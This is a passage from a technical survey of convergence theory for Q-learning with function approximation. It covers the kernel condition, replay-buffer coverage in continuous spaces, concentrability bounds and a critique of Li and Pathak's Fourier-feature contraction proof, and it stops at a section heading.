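In the diverging example above, the kernel condition is much stricter than convergence requires. Raising the squared value of each state's own feature from 0.1 to anything above 0.37 makes the update converge with small enough steps, but the kernel condition requires a value above 37.

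Other tests cover several updates together. Lee and Lim write linear Q-learning as a system that switches between matrices, one for each policy that could be greedy, and compute the fastest long-run growth that any sequence of these matrices can produce. If that growth factor is below 1, the update is a contraction in a specially constructed norm, though the largest error may rise temporarily. This test is also sufficient but not necessary for convergence. In one of their examples, a single state has two actions with features 1 and −2. One matrix multiplies the weight by 0.397 and the other by −1.304, so repeating the second would make the weight diverge. But the second matrix applies only when the weight is negative, and one application makes the weight positive. The first matrix applies from then on, and the weight shrinks to zero.

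*Understanding the theoretical properties of projected Bellman equation* (Lim and Lee, 2025), an earlier paper by the same researchers, gives a dominance condition that does not require the critic to be a table. The condition applies to a matrix with one row per weight instead of one row per state-action pair. It covers tables as well as models with few features, though it becomes harder to satisfy as features are added. The matrix includes the transition probabilities, so K and ρ are not enough to check the condition. The solution it guarantees may also differ from Q∗ and lead to a suboptimal policy.

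*Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL* (Yue, Lu et al., 2023) uses a test to determine whether neural critics converge or diverge, but the test works only once the kernel and the greedy actions have settled.

### Updates that change during training

Because K and ρ change during training, Achiam and colleagues use a theorem about sequences of different updates that share a fixed point. Each update multiplies the distance to that point by at most its own modulus. After k updates, the distance is therefore at most the initial distance times the product of the k moduli.

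They conclude that the values converge if every modulus from some step onwards is below 1. This needs one more assumption, because a product of numbers below 1 does not have to approach zero. If the moduli are 1 − 1/4, 1 − 1/9, 1 − 1/16 and so on, their product approaches 1/2, and half of the initial error may never disappear. The conclusion holds if the moduli all stay below some fixed number less than 1, or if the gaps between the moduli and 1 add up to infinity. For a fixed kernel and buffer, each gap is proportional to α, so the second condition amounts to the usual rule that step sizes must not shrink too fast.

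Preserving the shared fixed point is a bigger problem. Under the kernel condition, KD is invertible, so an update leaves Q unchanged only if TQ = Q, and the only solution is Q∗, regardless of K and ρ. A network with fewer weights than state-action pairs loses this property because its K is singular, so errors at different pairs can cancel and leave a wrong Q unchanged.

Achiam and colleagues point out that Q∗ may also lie outside the set of functions the network can represent. Training can then settle only on a compromise that depends on the buffer. Suppose two self-looping states have rewards of 0 and 1, so that their true values at γ = 0.9 are 0 and 10, and the approximator has one weight that gives both states the same value. The update settles at 10 times the second state's share of the buffer. If that share rises from 20% to 60% as the agent's behaviour changes, the fixed point moves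 from 2 to 6. Each update contracts towards its own fixed point, but the sequence has no single point to reach. Lee and Lim note that with a maximum over actions, such a compromise may not exist, or there may be several.

Achiam and colleagues accept that convergence to Q∗ cannot be attained with the networks in common use. They still treat the theorem as a reason to think that lessons from a constant update also apply to a changing one.

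### Four ways to fail

From these results, Achiam and colleagues derive four ways in which deep Q-learning is likely to go wrong.

| Failure mode | Cause | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Linearization breaks | The step size is so large that the squared terms matter | The change in Q no longer follows the Bellman errors |
| Overshooting | The linear formula holds, but αK(x, x)ρ(x) is too large | The value jumps past its target and the error can grow |
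| Over-generalization | K has large off-diagonal entries | Corrections at some pairs increase the errors at others |
| Extrapolation error | The buffer lacks some pairs or contains too few examples of them | Generalization alone sets their values, and bootstrapping spreads the errors |

Fujimoto and colleagues identified and named extrapolation error in 2018. The four can be hard to tell apart in a training run, because one can trigger another. Over-generalization and extrapolation error are a particularly bad combination. Suppose a state-action pair x in the buffer leads to a state where the highest-valued action gives a pair y that is missing from the buffer. All rewards are zero, so both true values are 0, but the estimate starts at 0 for x and 1 for y. Let γ be 0.9 and K(x, x) be 1. Training raises the estimate at x towards its target of 0.9. If K(y, x) is 0, the estimate at y stays at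 1 and the estimate at x ends at 0.9, which is wrong but stable. If K(y, x) is 0.8, each increase at x also raises the estimate at y, which raises the target for x again, and the estimate at y settles at about 3.6. If K(y, x) is above 1.11, both estimates grow without limit.

Achiam and colleagues also sort the existing remedies by the factor they change. Collecting far more data and exploring more widely change D, which reduces the number of missing pairs. Target networks, clipped errors and two critics change the error term TQ − Q. They suspect that these methods work by slowing the spread of bad values until new data or averaging corrects them. They knew of no earlier method that treated K as the root cause of overshooting and over-generalization, so they designed an algorithm, PreQN, which tries to cancel the effect of K within each training batch.

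## Replay-buffer coverage in continuous spaces

The kernel condition restricts the buffer distribution ρ as well as the kernel, since the right-hand side of its inequality is zero for any state-action pair with probability zero. An agent in a tabular problem can give every pair positive probability by trying them all, but no finite buffer can do this in a continuous space, which has infinitely many pairs. Convergence theory for continuous spaces therefore uses weaker forms of coverage, most of which bound the average error instead of the largest error.

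### One missing entry in a table

As in the previous section, a table's update has modulus 1 − α(1 − γ)ρ_min, where ρ_min is the probability of the rarest pair. The proof by Achiam and colleagues requires α to be below 1/ρ_max, where ρ_max is the probability of the most common pair, so the modulus exceeds 1 − (1 − γ)ρ_min/ρ_max. If the rarest pair is a thousand times less likely than the most common one and γ is 0.99, the bound guarantees that the error halves only after at least 69,000 updates.

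If a state-action pair is missing from the buffer, ρ_min is 0 and the update is only a non-expansion. The missing entry never changes, so if two tables differ in that entry, the difference never shrinks. For example, if the bus engine buffer contains every pair except replacing a high-mileage engine, training converges to values that depend on the initial estimate for that pair.

| State and action | Q∗ | Missing entry starts at 0 | Missing entry starts at 20 |
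|---|---|---|---|
| Low, keep | 5.34 | 3.45 | 18.18 |
| Low, replace | 4.31 | 2.61 | 15.86 |
| High, keep | 4.08 | 2.00 | 18.20 |
| High, replace (missing) | 4.31 | 0 | 20 |

All four values are wrong in both cases, although the buffer has unlimited data on three of them. If the missing entry starts at 20, the greedy policy replaces the worn engine, and an agent that is still collecting data will record the result and correct the estimate. If it starts at 0, the greedy policy keeps the worn engine forever, and only deliberate exploration would reveal the mistake.

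Achiam and colleagues conclude that initial values matter most when data are scarce, as they are at the start of training. Van Hasselt and colleagues found in 2018 that deep Q-learning was most likely to diverge at that stage. BCQ, which Fujimoto and colleagues designed for fixed data sets, avoids the problem by keeping state-action pairs that are missing from the data out of the maximum in the backup.

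### Why the kernel condition fails in a continuous space

If the buffer distribution over a continuous space has a density, as it does when an agent adds Gaussian noise to its actions and the states vary smoothly, each state-action pair has probability zero. The diagonal term K(x, x)ρ(x) is then zero. The sum over all other pairs becomes an average of |K(x, y)| over the buffer, which is positive if the buffer has any data near x. The kernel condition requires this average to be smaller than the diagonal term, so it fails at any such x. If the buffer has no data near x, both sides may be zero, in which case the value at x never changes.

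The update also stops being a sup-norm contraction, whatever the environment. Suppose K has no negative entries, the buffer never draws x, and Q₁ is d higher than Q₂ at x and d lower everywhere else. At every other pair, the two targets differ by at most γd, so the TD error for Q₁ exceeds the one for Q₂ by at least (1 − γ)d. The update therefore raises Q₁ relative to Q₂, and the kernel spreads this increase to x, where the gap grows beyond d. Continuous functions can come arbitrarily close to this example with a narrow enough spike at x. The example does not apply to a critic whose outputs cannot change that sharply.

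A real buffer holds a finite number of transitions, so each stored state-action pair has a positive probability of being sampled. But computing the targets also requires the value of the best action at each next state. With continuous actions, that next state and action are almost never stored together in the buffer, so the pairs used to compute the targets still have probability zero.

### How far apart grid points must be

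On a grid, every pair has positive probability again. For example, the points might be evenly spaced on a line and sampled equally often, with a Gaussian kernel K(x, y) = exp(−|x − y|²/2l²) of width l. At γ = 0.99, the off-diagonal entries in each row must add up to less than 1/199. The two nearest neighbours, at distance h, contribute 2·exp(−h²/2l²), so h must be more than about 3.5 widths.

At that spacing, raising the value at one grid point by 1 raises its neighbours by only 0.0025, so there is almost no generalisation between grid points. A state-action pair midway between two grid points rises by only 0.45 when the values at both points rise by 1. Halving the spacing without narrowing the kernel increases the off-diagonal sum to 0.45, which is 90 times the limit. A finer grid therefore needs a proportionally narrower kernel, so the critic still behaves like a table, with more entries.

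The number of state-action pairs in the grid grows quickly with dimension. HalfCheetah, a standard benchmark in which a simulated two-legged robot learns to run, has 17 state variables and 6 motor torques. In these 23 dimensions, the spacing must be at least 4.3 widths. Even with two values per variable, the grid has 8.4 million pairs, more than eight times what a buffer of a million transitions can hold.

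### Coverage as a bounded ratio

In each round, fitted Q-iteration computes the targets and completes a regression on them. Its guarantees require much less of the data. They measure each round's error by ε, the root-mean-square residual over the buffer, where the residual is the difference between the fitted function and the exact backup it was meant to match. A small ε is useful only if the policy visits states and actions that the buffer covers.

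The concentrability coefficient C measures this. It is the largest factor by which any sequence of policies can make a state-action pair more probable than it is in the buffer. Let ν be the distribution of pairs that some policies visit, and let w = ν/ρ be its ratio to the buffer distribution, which is at most C. The average residual over ν is the average of w times the residual over ρ, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

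average of |residual| over ν ≤ √(average of w² over ρ) · ε ≤ √C · ε.

The last step holds because averaging w² over ρ is the same as averaging w over ν.

Haußmann, Çelikok and Kandemir (2026), in *Fitted Q-Iteration with Continuous Actions and Adaptive Data*, follow an argument by Munos to add up these errors over K rounds. Averaged over the starting states, the return of the final greedy policy falls short of the optimum by at most

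4√C · ε/(1 − γ)² + 4γᴷ · (largest initial error)/(1 − γ),

where ε is now the largest value in any round. In the bus engine problem, a buffer with equal shares of the four pairs has C = 4. If replacing a high-mileage engine makes up only 1% of the data, C is 100, because a policy can start at high mileage and replace the engine at once. If that pair is missing, C is infinite.

The guarantee puts no condition on the kernel, so the critic may generalize arbitrarily widely. But the bound is useful only if ε is small, and coverage alone does not ensure that. In the two-state example that diverged earlier, equal weights on both states give C = 2, but the values θ and 2θ cannot represent the two equal targets. The residual therefore grows with θ, and the bound still holds but becomes too loose to be useful. Theorists usually rule this out by assuming Bellman completeness, which means that the backup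 of any function in the class is also in the class.

Chen and Jiang showed in 2019 that value-based methods need a coverage assumption to learn from fixed data. Foster and colleagues showed in 2022 that coverage is not enough without further structure such as completeness, even if the function class contains Q∗.

### Neural networks with finitely many actions

Fan, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Deep Q-Learning*, extended this kind of guarantee to deep ReLU networks. They analysed a simplified version of DQN in which one exact round of fitted Q-iteration replaces training against each fixed target network, and independent samples from a fixed distribution replace the replay buffer. They also assumed that each regression finds the best-fitting network, so the theorem does not address whether gradient descent would find it.

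If the rewards and transition probabilities have smoothness β (roughly, the number of derivatives they have) and the state has r dimensions, the error shrinks as n^(−β/(2β+r)) with n samples per round, up to logarithmic factors. This is the best possible rate for regression on functions of that smoothness. With β = 1 and 17 state variables, halving the error takes about 520,000 times as many samples. If the backup is a sum of functions of one variable each, it takes only 8 times as many under the same theorem. In Fan and colleagues' analysis, any efficiency therefore comes from the structure of the problem, which the network can exploit even if that structure isn't specified in advance.

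Their bound is also proportional to the number of actions, so it gives no guarantee for continuous control.

### Smoothed coverage for continuous actions

With continuous actions, the concentrability coefficient is infinite for the same reason that the kernel condition fails. A greedy policy picks one exact action in each state, and that action has probability zero in a buffer collected with Gaussian noise. Haußmann and colleagues prove that the coefficient is infinite for every deterministic policy if the exploration noise gives each individual action probability zero.

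They get around this by smoothing the policy in the proof, without changing the algorithm. At each state, they replace the greedy action with a random action from a window of radius σ around it. If the buffer has a minimum density of actions everywhere, the ratio of the smoothed distribution to the buffer is finite and of order σ^(−d_A), where d_A is the number of action dimensions. The smoothing introduces an error, because the residual at the greedy action may differ from the residual nearby. If the residual changes by at most L per unit of action, this error is at most Lσ. Up to constants, the average residual along the greedy policy is then at most

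σ^(−d_A/2) · ε + Lσ.

Widening the window reduces the first term but increases the second. The best width makes both terms proportional to ε^(2/(d_A+2)). HalfCheetah has six torques (d_A = 6), so the exponent is 1/4 and an ε of 0.01 contributes a factor of 0.32.

When the regression error shrinks as 1/√N with N transitions, this gives the rates below, up to logarithmic factors. The last column gives the increase in data needed to halve the bound in a problem of HalfCheetah's size.

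| Setting | Loss of the final policy | Data to halve it |
|---|---|---|
| Finitely many actions | N^(−1/2) | 4 times |
| Continuous actions, residuals with bounded slope | N^(−1/(d_A+2)) | 256 times |
| Continuous actions, residuals with slopes that also change at a bounded rate | N^(−2/(d_A+4)) | 32 times |
| Deterministic dynamics, random restarts, d_S state dimensions | N^(−1/(d_S+d_A+2)) | 34 million times |

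The first three rows assume dynamics random enough that no policy can steer the system to one exact state. Physics simulators like the one behind HalfCheetah are deterministic, so a policy may be able to do this. The proof then has to smooth over states as well as actions, which introduces a dependence on the state dimension.

For the two middle rows, Haußmann and colleagues show that no learner can improve the exponent without further assumptions. They hide a small bump in the reward in one of about σ^(−d_A) separate regions of the action space, each of radius σ. A learner must sample every region often enough to tell the bump from noise. The corresponding lower bound for deterministic dynamics applies only to learners that draw their states from a spread-out distribution, as happens with restarts. In the example behind that bound, an agent that followed a trajectory would reach the important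 state after one step, so the state dimension would not increase the number of samples it needs.

The upper bounds require a minimum density of data over the whole state-action space. An agent can cover the action space by choosing a fixed share of its actions at random, though it keeps losing reward for as long as it explores. Covering the state space requires restarts from all over it, or dynamics that scatter the agent widely. HalfCheetah episodes all start from nearly the same pose, so an ordinary training run does not provide this coverage.

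### Coverage relative to the critic

Density ratios don't account for what the critic can represent. If a robot's buffer contains speeds spread evenly from 0 to 2 metres a second and the policy chooses 3, the ratio is infinite. But if the residual is a straight line in speed, its size at 3 is at most √13 ≈ 3.6 times its root-mean-square size over the data, because a line that stays close to zero over the data cannot be far from zero just outside it.

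Haußmann and colleagues prove a general version for critics that are linear in a set of features and closed under the Bellman backup. Their bound replaces C with κ²/λ, where κ bounds the length of the feature vector and λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the features' average outer product over the buffer. The result needs no density, so it also covers an agent that follows a single trajectory, and it recovers the N^(−1/2) rate. However, the eigenvalues add up to at most κ², so κ²/λ is at least the number of features. A lazy network has one feature per weight, so a HalfCheetah critic with two hidden layers of 256 units has 72,193 features. For that critic, the bound multiplies ε by at least 269, and then by 4/(1 − γ)².

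Lin, Miao and Zhang (2026), in *Finite-Sample Theory for Fitted Q-Iteration When Actions Are Functions*, study actions that are whole curves, such as a robot's movement over time, for which no ordinary density exists. They ask how well the data can detect the errors that a given critic class could make. In their main example, the logged curves are rough and the policies choose smooth ones, so the policies' actions always lie at least a fixed distance from the data. The critic's error on those actions is still at most proportional to the 8/9 power of its error on the data. This guarantee requires showing that the policies' actions do not strongly amplify the critic's errors in directions that the data barely explore. Smooth policies alone are not enough for this, but the paper gives sufficient conditions for kernel regression and for one type of neural network.

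### Reusing stored transitions

Haußmann and colleagues let the data depend on everything the agent has learned so far, but they require that each transition be used in only one regression. With fresh data, the critic that computes the targets is fixed before the agent observes the next states, so chance variation in those states averages out. With replay, the critic has already trained on the same next states, so its errors may be correlated with the noise in those states, and the averaging argument fails.

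Their results therefore do not cover SAC and TD3, two widely used actor-critic algorithms that draw from a replay buffer throughout training. They also assume exact maximization over actions, which these algorithms approximate with an actor network. Haußmann and colleagues cover the case where every round reuses a single data set of independent samples, and Lin and colleagues allow the reuse of fixed trajectories. Both analyses require controlling the regression error for every target function that could arise, and neither covers an agent that adds to the data as it learns.

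Using each transition only once leaves little data for each regression. The term in γᴷ becomes negligible after about log N/(1 − γ) rounds, which is 1,382 rounds for a million transitions at γ = 0.99. Each regression then gets about 724 transitions.

### From an average error to the largest error

A bound on the average error can also give a bound on the largest one, if the error cannot change too quickly and the data reach everywhere. Nguyen (2026), in *Decoupled Continuous-Time Reinforcement Learning via Hamiltonian Flow*, gives the argument. Let g be the error of a fitted function over m dimensions of state and action, let it change by at most L per unit of distance, and let M be its largest absolute value. Within a distance of M/(2L) of the point where g reaches M, its absolute value is still at least M/2. If the buffer density is at least p everywhere, the ball of that radius has probability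 at least p·c·(M/2L)^m, where c is the volume of a unit ball. The mean squared error ε² is at least the contribution of this ball:

ε² ≥ (M/2)² · p · c · (M/2L)^m.

Solving for M gives

M ≤ [2^(m+2) · L^m/(p·c)]^(1/(m+2)) · ε^(2/(m+2)).

The exponent 2/(m + 2) is 2/3 on a line and shrinks as the dimension m grows. With m = 23 it is 0.08, so an ε of 0.01 contributes a factor of 0.69. Reducing that factor to 0.1 would take an ε of about 3 × 10⁻¹³. The bound is this weak because an error confined to a small ball in 23 dimensions hardly affects the average.

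Nguyen's proof assumes that the ball lies entirely inside the state-action space. However, only 1/2²³ of a small ball centered at a corner of a 23-dimensional box lies inside the box. Correcting for this multiplies the bound by up to 1.9 and leaves the exponent unchanged.

Combining this result with the exact backup gives a sup-norm guarantee for fitted Q-iteration. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ and adds at most M, so the error eventually falls to about M/(1 − γ), which is 100M at γ = 0.99. By Singh and Yee's bound, the greedy policy may then lose up to 20,000M. The concentrability bound depends on γ in the same way, but it has √C · ε in place of M, so it avoids the exponent whenever C is finite.

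Nguyen applies the transfer to an algorithm for decisions at irregular times, and chooses the number of samples in each iteration to offset the exponent. The first iteration uses one sample, the second 2^(m+2) and the third 3^(m+2). With m = 23, the second iteration alone needs 34 million samples. In the experiments, the same type of agent trained for one million steps on each of most simulated control tasks, including a running cheetah, and earned higher returns than SAC and TD3. The sample schedule in the theorem therefore cannot explain how quickly the agent learned.

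## The infinite-width proof for Fourier-feature networks

Li and Pathak (2021), in *Functional Regularization for Reinforcement Learning via Learned Fourier Features*, applied the kernel condition to a neural critic whose first layer passes the state and action through sine and cosine functions, known as Fourier features. The initial spread σ of their frequencies controls how local the kernel is. They prove in an appendix that the update is a sup-norm contraction if σ is large enough. The proof assumes finitely many state-action pairs, all equally common in the buffer, which no continuous-control run can provide. It also requires a large σ, but small values worked best in the paper's experiments.

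### A network of sines and cosines

The idea came from computer graphics. In *Fourier Features Let Networks Learn High Frequency Functions in Low Dimensional Domains*, Tancik, Srinivasan and colleagues (2020) trained networks to output a pixel's color from its coordinates. An ordinary ReLU network produced blurry images, because gradient descent learns each frequency at a rate proportional to the corresponding eigenvalue of the network's kernel, and these eigenvalues fall quickly with frequency. The images became sharp when the network instead received sines and cosines of the coordinates at random frequencies.

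Li and Pathak made the frequencies trainable, appended the raw input to the features, and placed two hidden ReLU layers on top. For the proof they used a simpler network with only the features and one layer of output weights:

f(x) = √(2/m) · Σ [ wᵢ sin(bᵢ · x) + vᵢ cos(bᵢ · x) ], summed over m/2 frequencies.

The input x is a state-action pair, written as a vector of length 1. The entries of each frequency vector bᵢ start as draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and the output weights wᵢ and vᵢ start as standard normal draws. Training adjusts all of them.

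The kernel is the inner product of the gradients at two inputs x and y, so the output weights and the frequencies each contribute a part. The gradients for the output weights are √(2/m) sin(bᵢ · x) and √(2/m) cos(bᵢ · x). Since sin p sin q + cos p cos q = cos(p − q), their products at x and y add up to

(2/m) · Σ cos(bᵢ · (x − y)).

This is an average over m/2 random frequencies, and as m grows it converges to its expected value, exp(−σ²|x − y|²/2), where |x − y| is the ordinary distance between the inputs. The gradient for a frequency vector is √(2/m) (wᵢ cos(bᵢ · x) − vᵢ sin(bᵢ · x)) · x. In the inner product, wᵢ² and vᵢ² average to 1 and wᵢvᵢ averages to 0, which leaves the same exponential multiplied by x · y. On the unit sphere, x · y is the cosine of the angle θ between the inputs and |x − y|² is 2(1 − cos θ), so the two parts add up to

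K(x, y) = (1 + cos θ) · exp(σ²(cos θ − 1)).

The diagonal entry is always 2. The table shows how much training on one pair changes the output at other pairs, relative to the change at the trained pair.

| σ | Angle at which the effect falls to half | Effect 8.1° away | Effect 90° away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 90° | 0.995 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 56° | 0.985 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 6.7° | 0.37 | 0 |
| 35 | 1.9° | 0.000005 | 0 |

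At σ = 0.001 the exponential is almost exactly 1, so the kernel is nearly 1 + cos θ, the kernel of a linear model with an intercept. At σ = 35 the network behaves almost like a lookup table.

de Avila Belbute-Peres and Kolter (2022), in *Simple initialization and parametrization of sinusoidal networks via their kernel bandwidth*, studied similar networks for fitting images and solving differential equations. They also found a nearly Gaussian kernel whose width is inversely proportional to a frequency scale.

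### The theorem and its missing condition

The proof needs K to stay constant. Jacot (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved this for infinitely wide networks, and St-Arnaud and colleagues show that K stays constant even when the training batches and bootstrapped targets change, as long as the total training signal over the run stays finite. Infinite width alone does not guarantee a constant K, because an infinitely wide network either behaves like a kernel method or learns new features, depending on how its weights and learning rates scale with width (Yang and Littwin, 2023, *Tensor Programs IVb*). The factor √(2/m) in the formula for f gives the kernel behaviour.

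Suppose there are N + 1 state-action pairs and the cosine of the angle between any two of them is below 1 − δ. K increases with cos θ, so every off-diagonal entry is below (2 − δ) · exp(−δσ²). With equal buffer probabilities, ρ cancels from the second inequality of the kernel condition, which then holds if

(1 + γ) · N · (2 − δ) · exp(−δσ²) ≤ 2(1 − γ).

Solving for σ gives

σ² ≥ (1/δ) · log[ N(1 + γ)(2 − δ) / (2(1 − γ)) ].

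The first inequality limits the step size α to less than (N + 1)/2, which is easy to satisfy.

With N = 1,000, γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the number in the brackets is about 198,000 and its logarithm is 12.2, so σ² must be at least 1,220 and σ must be at least about 35. The pairs are then at least 8.1° apart, while the effect of an update halves within 1.9°. The result depends mostly on δ.

| Smallest angle between pairs | δ | Required σ (N = 1,000, γ = 0.99) |
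|---|---|---|
| 60° | 0.5 | 4.9 |
| 26° | 0.1 | 11 |
| 8.1° | 0.01 | 35 |
| 2.6° | 0.001 | 110 |
| 0.8° | 0.0001 | 349 |

At δ = 0.01, a thousand times as many pairs would raise the required σ only from 35 to 44, because N appears inside the logarithm. The bound is also loose, because it places all N other pairs at the smallest allowed distance. On a circle, only 44 pairs fit more than 8.1° apart, and each has just two close neighbours. The formula gives σ = 30 in that case, although 24.3 would be enough.

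Li and Pathak's theorem states that the update is a contraction for any such network with a suitably small learning rate. This is false without a requirement on σ that appears only in the proof. At σ = 0.001, two perpendicular inputs have diagonal entries of 2 and an off-diagonal entry of 1. The ratio is the same as in the earlier two-state example, where one state leads to the other and an update enlarges the largest difference. Reducing the learning rate makes the enlargement smaller but never removes it.

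Li and Pathak also repeat an error from Achiam and colleagues, writing "less than or equal" where the condition should be "less than". The error is harmless here because Li and Pathak assume that every cosine is strictly below 1 − δ, so each off-diagonal entry is strictly below its bound. But at the smallest permitted σ, the modulus may be extremely close to 1. In the example, raising σ from 35 to 40 cuts the off-diagonal sum to about 2% of its limit.

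### Finite width, biases and ReLU layers

Li and Pathak found that the limiting kernel closely matched the kernels of ten randomly initialized networks of width 1,024, but the kernel condition requires a much closer match. At σ = 35, the limiting entry between neighbouring pairs is about 0.00001. In a network with 1,024 features, the average of 512 random cosines typically differs from its expected value by about 0.03. Over 1,000 other pairs, the output weights alone contribute absolute deviations totalling about 25, while the maximum allowed for the whole row is 0.01. Since the deviations shrink as 1/√m, where m is the number of features, the condition would hold only if m were more than six billion.

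An output bias violates the condition at every σ, even at infinite width and with only two pairs. Its gradient is 1 at every input, so it adds 1 to every entry of K. This raises the diagonal entries to 3 and every off-diagonal entry to at least 1.

ReLU layers on top of the features have a similar effect. Tancik and colleagues show that the kernel of such a network is the ReLU network's own kernel applied to the inner product of the two feature vectors. At large σ that inner product is close to zero for distinct pairs. The ReLU kernel is still positive there because ReLU units never output negative numbers, so any two inputs produce overlapping activity. With two hidden layers, the recursion that St-Arnaud and colleagues give for infinitely wide ReLU networks yields off-diagonal entries that are 23% of the diagonal. With 1,000 other pairs, these entries sum to about 45,000 times the limit.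 Training the frequencies as well increases the diagonal, but by far too little to meet the limit. The proof therefore does not extend to the critic that Li and Pathak used in their experiments, whatever the value of σ.

### Frequencies that grow during training

In the infinite-width limit the frequencies barely change, so their standard deviation σ keeps its initial value. In Li and Pathak's runs on simulated robots, the critic's σ generally rose from 0.001 or 0.003 to about 0.1. Their main text nevertheless describes the variance as "quite similar" to its initial value.

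In *Frequency and Generalization of Periodic Activation Functions in Reinforcement Learning*, Mavor-Parker, Sargent and colleagues (2024) trained two kinds of Fourier-feature critic from a range of initial scales on three simulated control tasks. The frequencies rose substantially during training and ended at similar values regardless of the initial scale. Mavor-Parker and colleagues attribute most of the increase to the general growth of network weights during training. De Avila Belbute-Peres and Kolter saw the same tendency when sine networks with a low frequency scale learned to fit an image, so it does not require bootstrapping.

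This growth leaves the critic far from the range where the theorem applies. The practical layer computes sin(2πb · x) instead of sin(b · x), so a practical σ must be multiplied by 2π to get the σ in the kernel formula. The threshold of 35 therefore corresponds to a practical σ of 5.6. Raising the practical σ from 0.001 to 0.1 narrows the two-layer kernel's half-height angle only from 90° to 72°.

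### How fast the update contracts

If the off-diagonal entries are negligible, the modulus from the kernel condition reduces to

β = 1 − α(1 − γ) · K(x, x) · ρ(x).

The step-size condition keeps αK(x, x)ρ(x) below 1, so β is always above γ. At γ = 0.99, the error therefore takes at least 69 updates to halve in the worst case, as in exact value iteration. Getting close to that speed with 1,001 equally likely pairs would require a step size of about 500.

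Li and Pathak set the critic's learning rate to 0.0001. With K(x, x) = 2 and ρ = 1/1001, the modulus is about 1 − 2 × 10⁻⁹, and halving the error takes about 350 million updates. A typical training run of a million updates would guarantee a reduction of only 0.2%. If the targets stayed fixed, the error would halve in about 3.5 million updates, and bootstrapping at γ = 0.99 multiplies that by 100.

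This rate is exact when, for example, every reward is 1, so that every true value is 100, and all the estimates start at 0. The error is then the same everywhere and shrinks by the factor β at each update. If σ is close to zero instead and the pairs are evenly balanced around the sphere, each update also raises the values of many other pairs, and the error halves after about 690,000 updates. Generalization makes learning 500 times faster here, even though the kernel violates the condition. Li and Pathak likewise caution that an algorithm that contracts slowly at every step can do much worse than one that improves a lot on average.

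The estimate of 350 million updates depends on the factor √(2/m). Practical code usually omits it and starts with smaller output weights. Without the factor, the diagonal entry of K for 1,024 features is about 512 instead of 2, and the same calculation gives about 1.4 million updates.

Both figures are for plain gradient descent. Li and Pathak trained with Adam, an optimizer that rescales each weight's gradient separately. Yang and Littwin show that very wide networks trained with Adam can still behave like a kernel method, but the equation for the outputs is no longer linear. Adam's first step moves each weight by about the learning rate, and the sign of the gradient determines the direction. In a network with 1,024 features and a learning rate of 0.0001, a first step on one transition changes the estimate by about 0.003 through the output weights alone, whether the error is 0.1 or 100.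 The formula Q + αKD(TQ − Q) does not describe this update, so neither the theorem nor the calculated speed applies.

### The direction and the scale of σ

Li and Pathak expected the infinite-width analysis to predict directions better than magnitudes. Their two-layer kernel implies that networks learn high frequencies faster when σ is larger. This agrees with the image results of Tancik and colleagues, where a small σ led to underfitting and a large one to overfitting.

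The two-layer kernel needs a much larger σ than practical networks do. On a circle of evenly spaced inputs, it covers the high frequencies only when σ is between about 100 and 1,000, whereas Tancik and colleagues fitted fine image details with σ between 1 and 10. The factor of 2π accounts for at most a sixfold difference. Li and Pathak then used a software library to compute the infinite-width kernel of a network with three hidden ReLU layers on top of the Fourier features, and found that σ between 1 and 10 was enough to learn high frequencies. They concluded that the two-layer model gets the direction of σ's effect right but does not accurately describe learning in networks of realistic size. The threshold of σ = 35 comes from the two-layer model, so it is not a usable setting for a deep critic.

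## Convergence results for wide networks in other norms

Convergence proofs that do not track the largest error can cover critics that generalize broadly. Some bound an average error over the state-action pairs that a policy visits, and others bound the distance between the network's weights and the weights at a fixed point. Most cover only evaluating a fixed policy from its own data, and the values the critic converges to can be far from Q∗.

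### Evaluating a policy from its own data

For a fixed policy π, the Bellman backup averages over the next action that π takes instead of maximizing over actions. If Pf is the average of a function f over the next state-action pair, the backup is T^π Q = r + γPQ. Its fixed point, Q^π, is the expected return of π from each pair. Temporal-difference (TD) learning is the sampled version of this backup. After each transition, it moves Q(x) towards r + γQ(x′), where x is the current pair and x′ is the next.

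The stationary distribution μ of π is the distribution over pairs that one more step of π leaves unchanged. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy proved in 1997 that TD learning with a linear approximator converges if the data follow μ. They measured errors in the weighted norm

‖f‖_μ = √( Σ μ(x) f(x)² ), summed over all pairs x.

If two value functions differ by e, their backups differ by γPe. The square of an average is at most the average of the squares, so (Pe)² is at most P(e²) at every pair. When a pair is drawn from μ, the next pair also has distribution μ, so P(e²) and e² have the same average under μ. The backup therefore contracts with modulus γ in the μ-weighted norm. A least-squares fit weighted by μ is an orthogonal projection in this norm, so it never increases the norm of a vector. The combined update thus has modulus γ for any set of features, including those that fail the row-sum criterion.

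The approximator with values θ and 2θ shows the difference between the two norms. The table starts from θ = 1, with true values of zero, γ = 0.9 and equal weight on both states. In the first environment, both states lead to state 2, as in the earlier example of divergence. In the second, each state leads to either state with probability ½, so the stationary distribution weights them equally.

| Environment | Measure of error | Start | After the backup | After the fit |
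|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both states lead to state 2 | Largest error | 2 | 1.80 | 2.16 |
| Both states lead to state 2 | Root-mean-square error | 1.58 | 1.80 | 1.71 |
| Next state is random | Largest error | 2 | 1.35 | 1.62 |
| Next state is random | Root-mean-square error | 1.58 | 1.35 | 1.28 |

The backup always shrinks the error in the sup-norm, but the fit may enlarge it. Switching to the weighted norm ensures that the fit never enlarges the error, but the backup may then do so if the weights do not match the dynamics.

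When a buffer distribution ρ replaces μ, the next pair can be x′ with probability greater than ρ(x′). If that probability is at most cρ(x′) for every x′, the backup's modulus in the ρ-weighted norm is at most γ√c. The constant c is a one-step analogue of the concentrability coefficient, and this bound guarantees a contraction only if c < 1/γ², which is about 1.02 at γ = 0.99. In the first environment, every transition leads to state 2, which has only half of the weight under ρ, so c = 2.

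The fixed point of the combined update equals Q^π only if the approximator can represent Q^π. For a linear approximator, the weighted distance from the fixed point to Q^π is at most 1/√(1 − γ²) times the distance from Q^π to the closest function the approximator can represent. That factor is 7.1 at γ = 0.99.

A small weighted error may also not help in choosing actions. Suppose the manager always keeps the bus engine. The engine soon reaches high mileage and stays there, so μ puts all its weight on "high, keep", which is worth 2.0 under this policy. The weighted error is zero if that entry is right. To improve the policy, the manager needs to know that replacing the engine once is worth 2.61, but the norm gives that entry no weight.

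### Lazy networks and the projected fixed point

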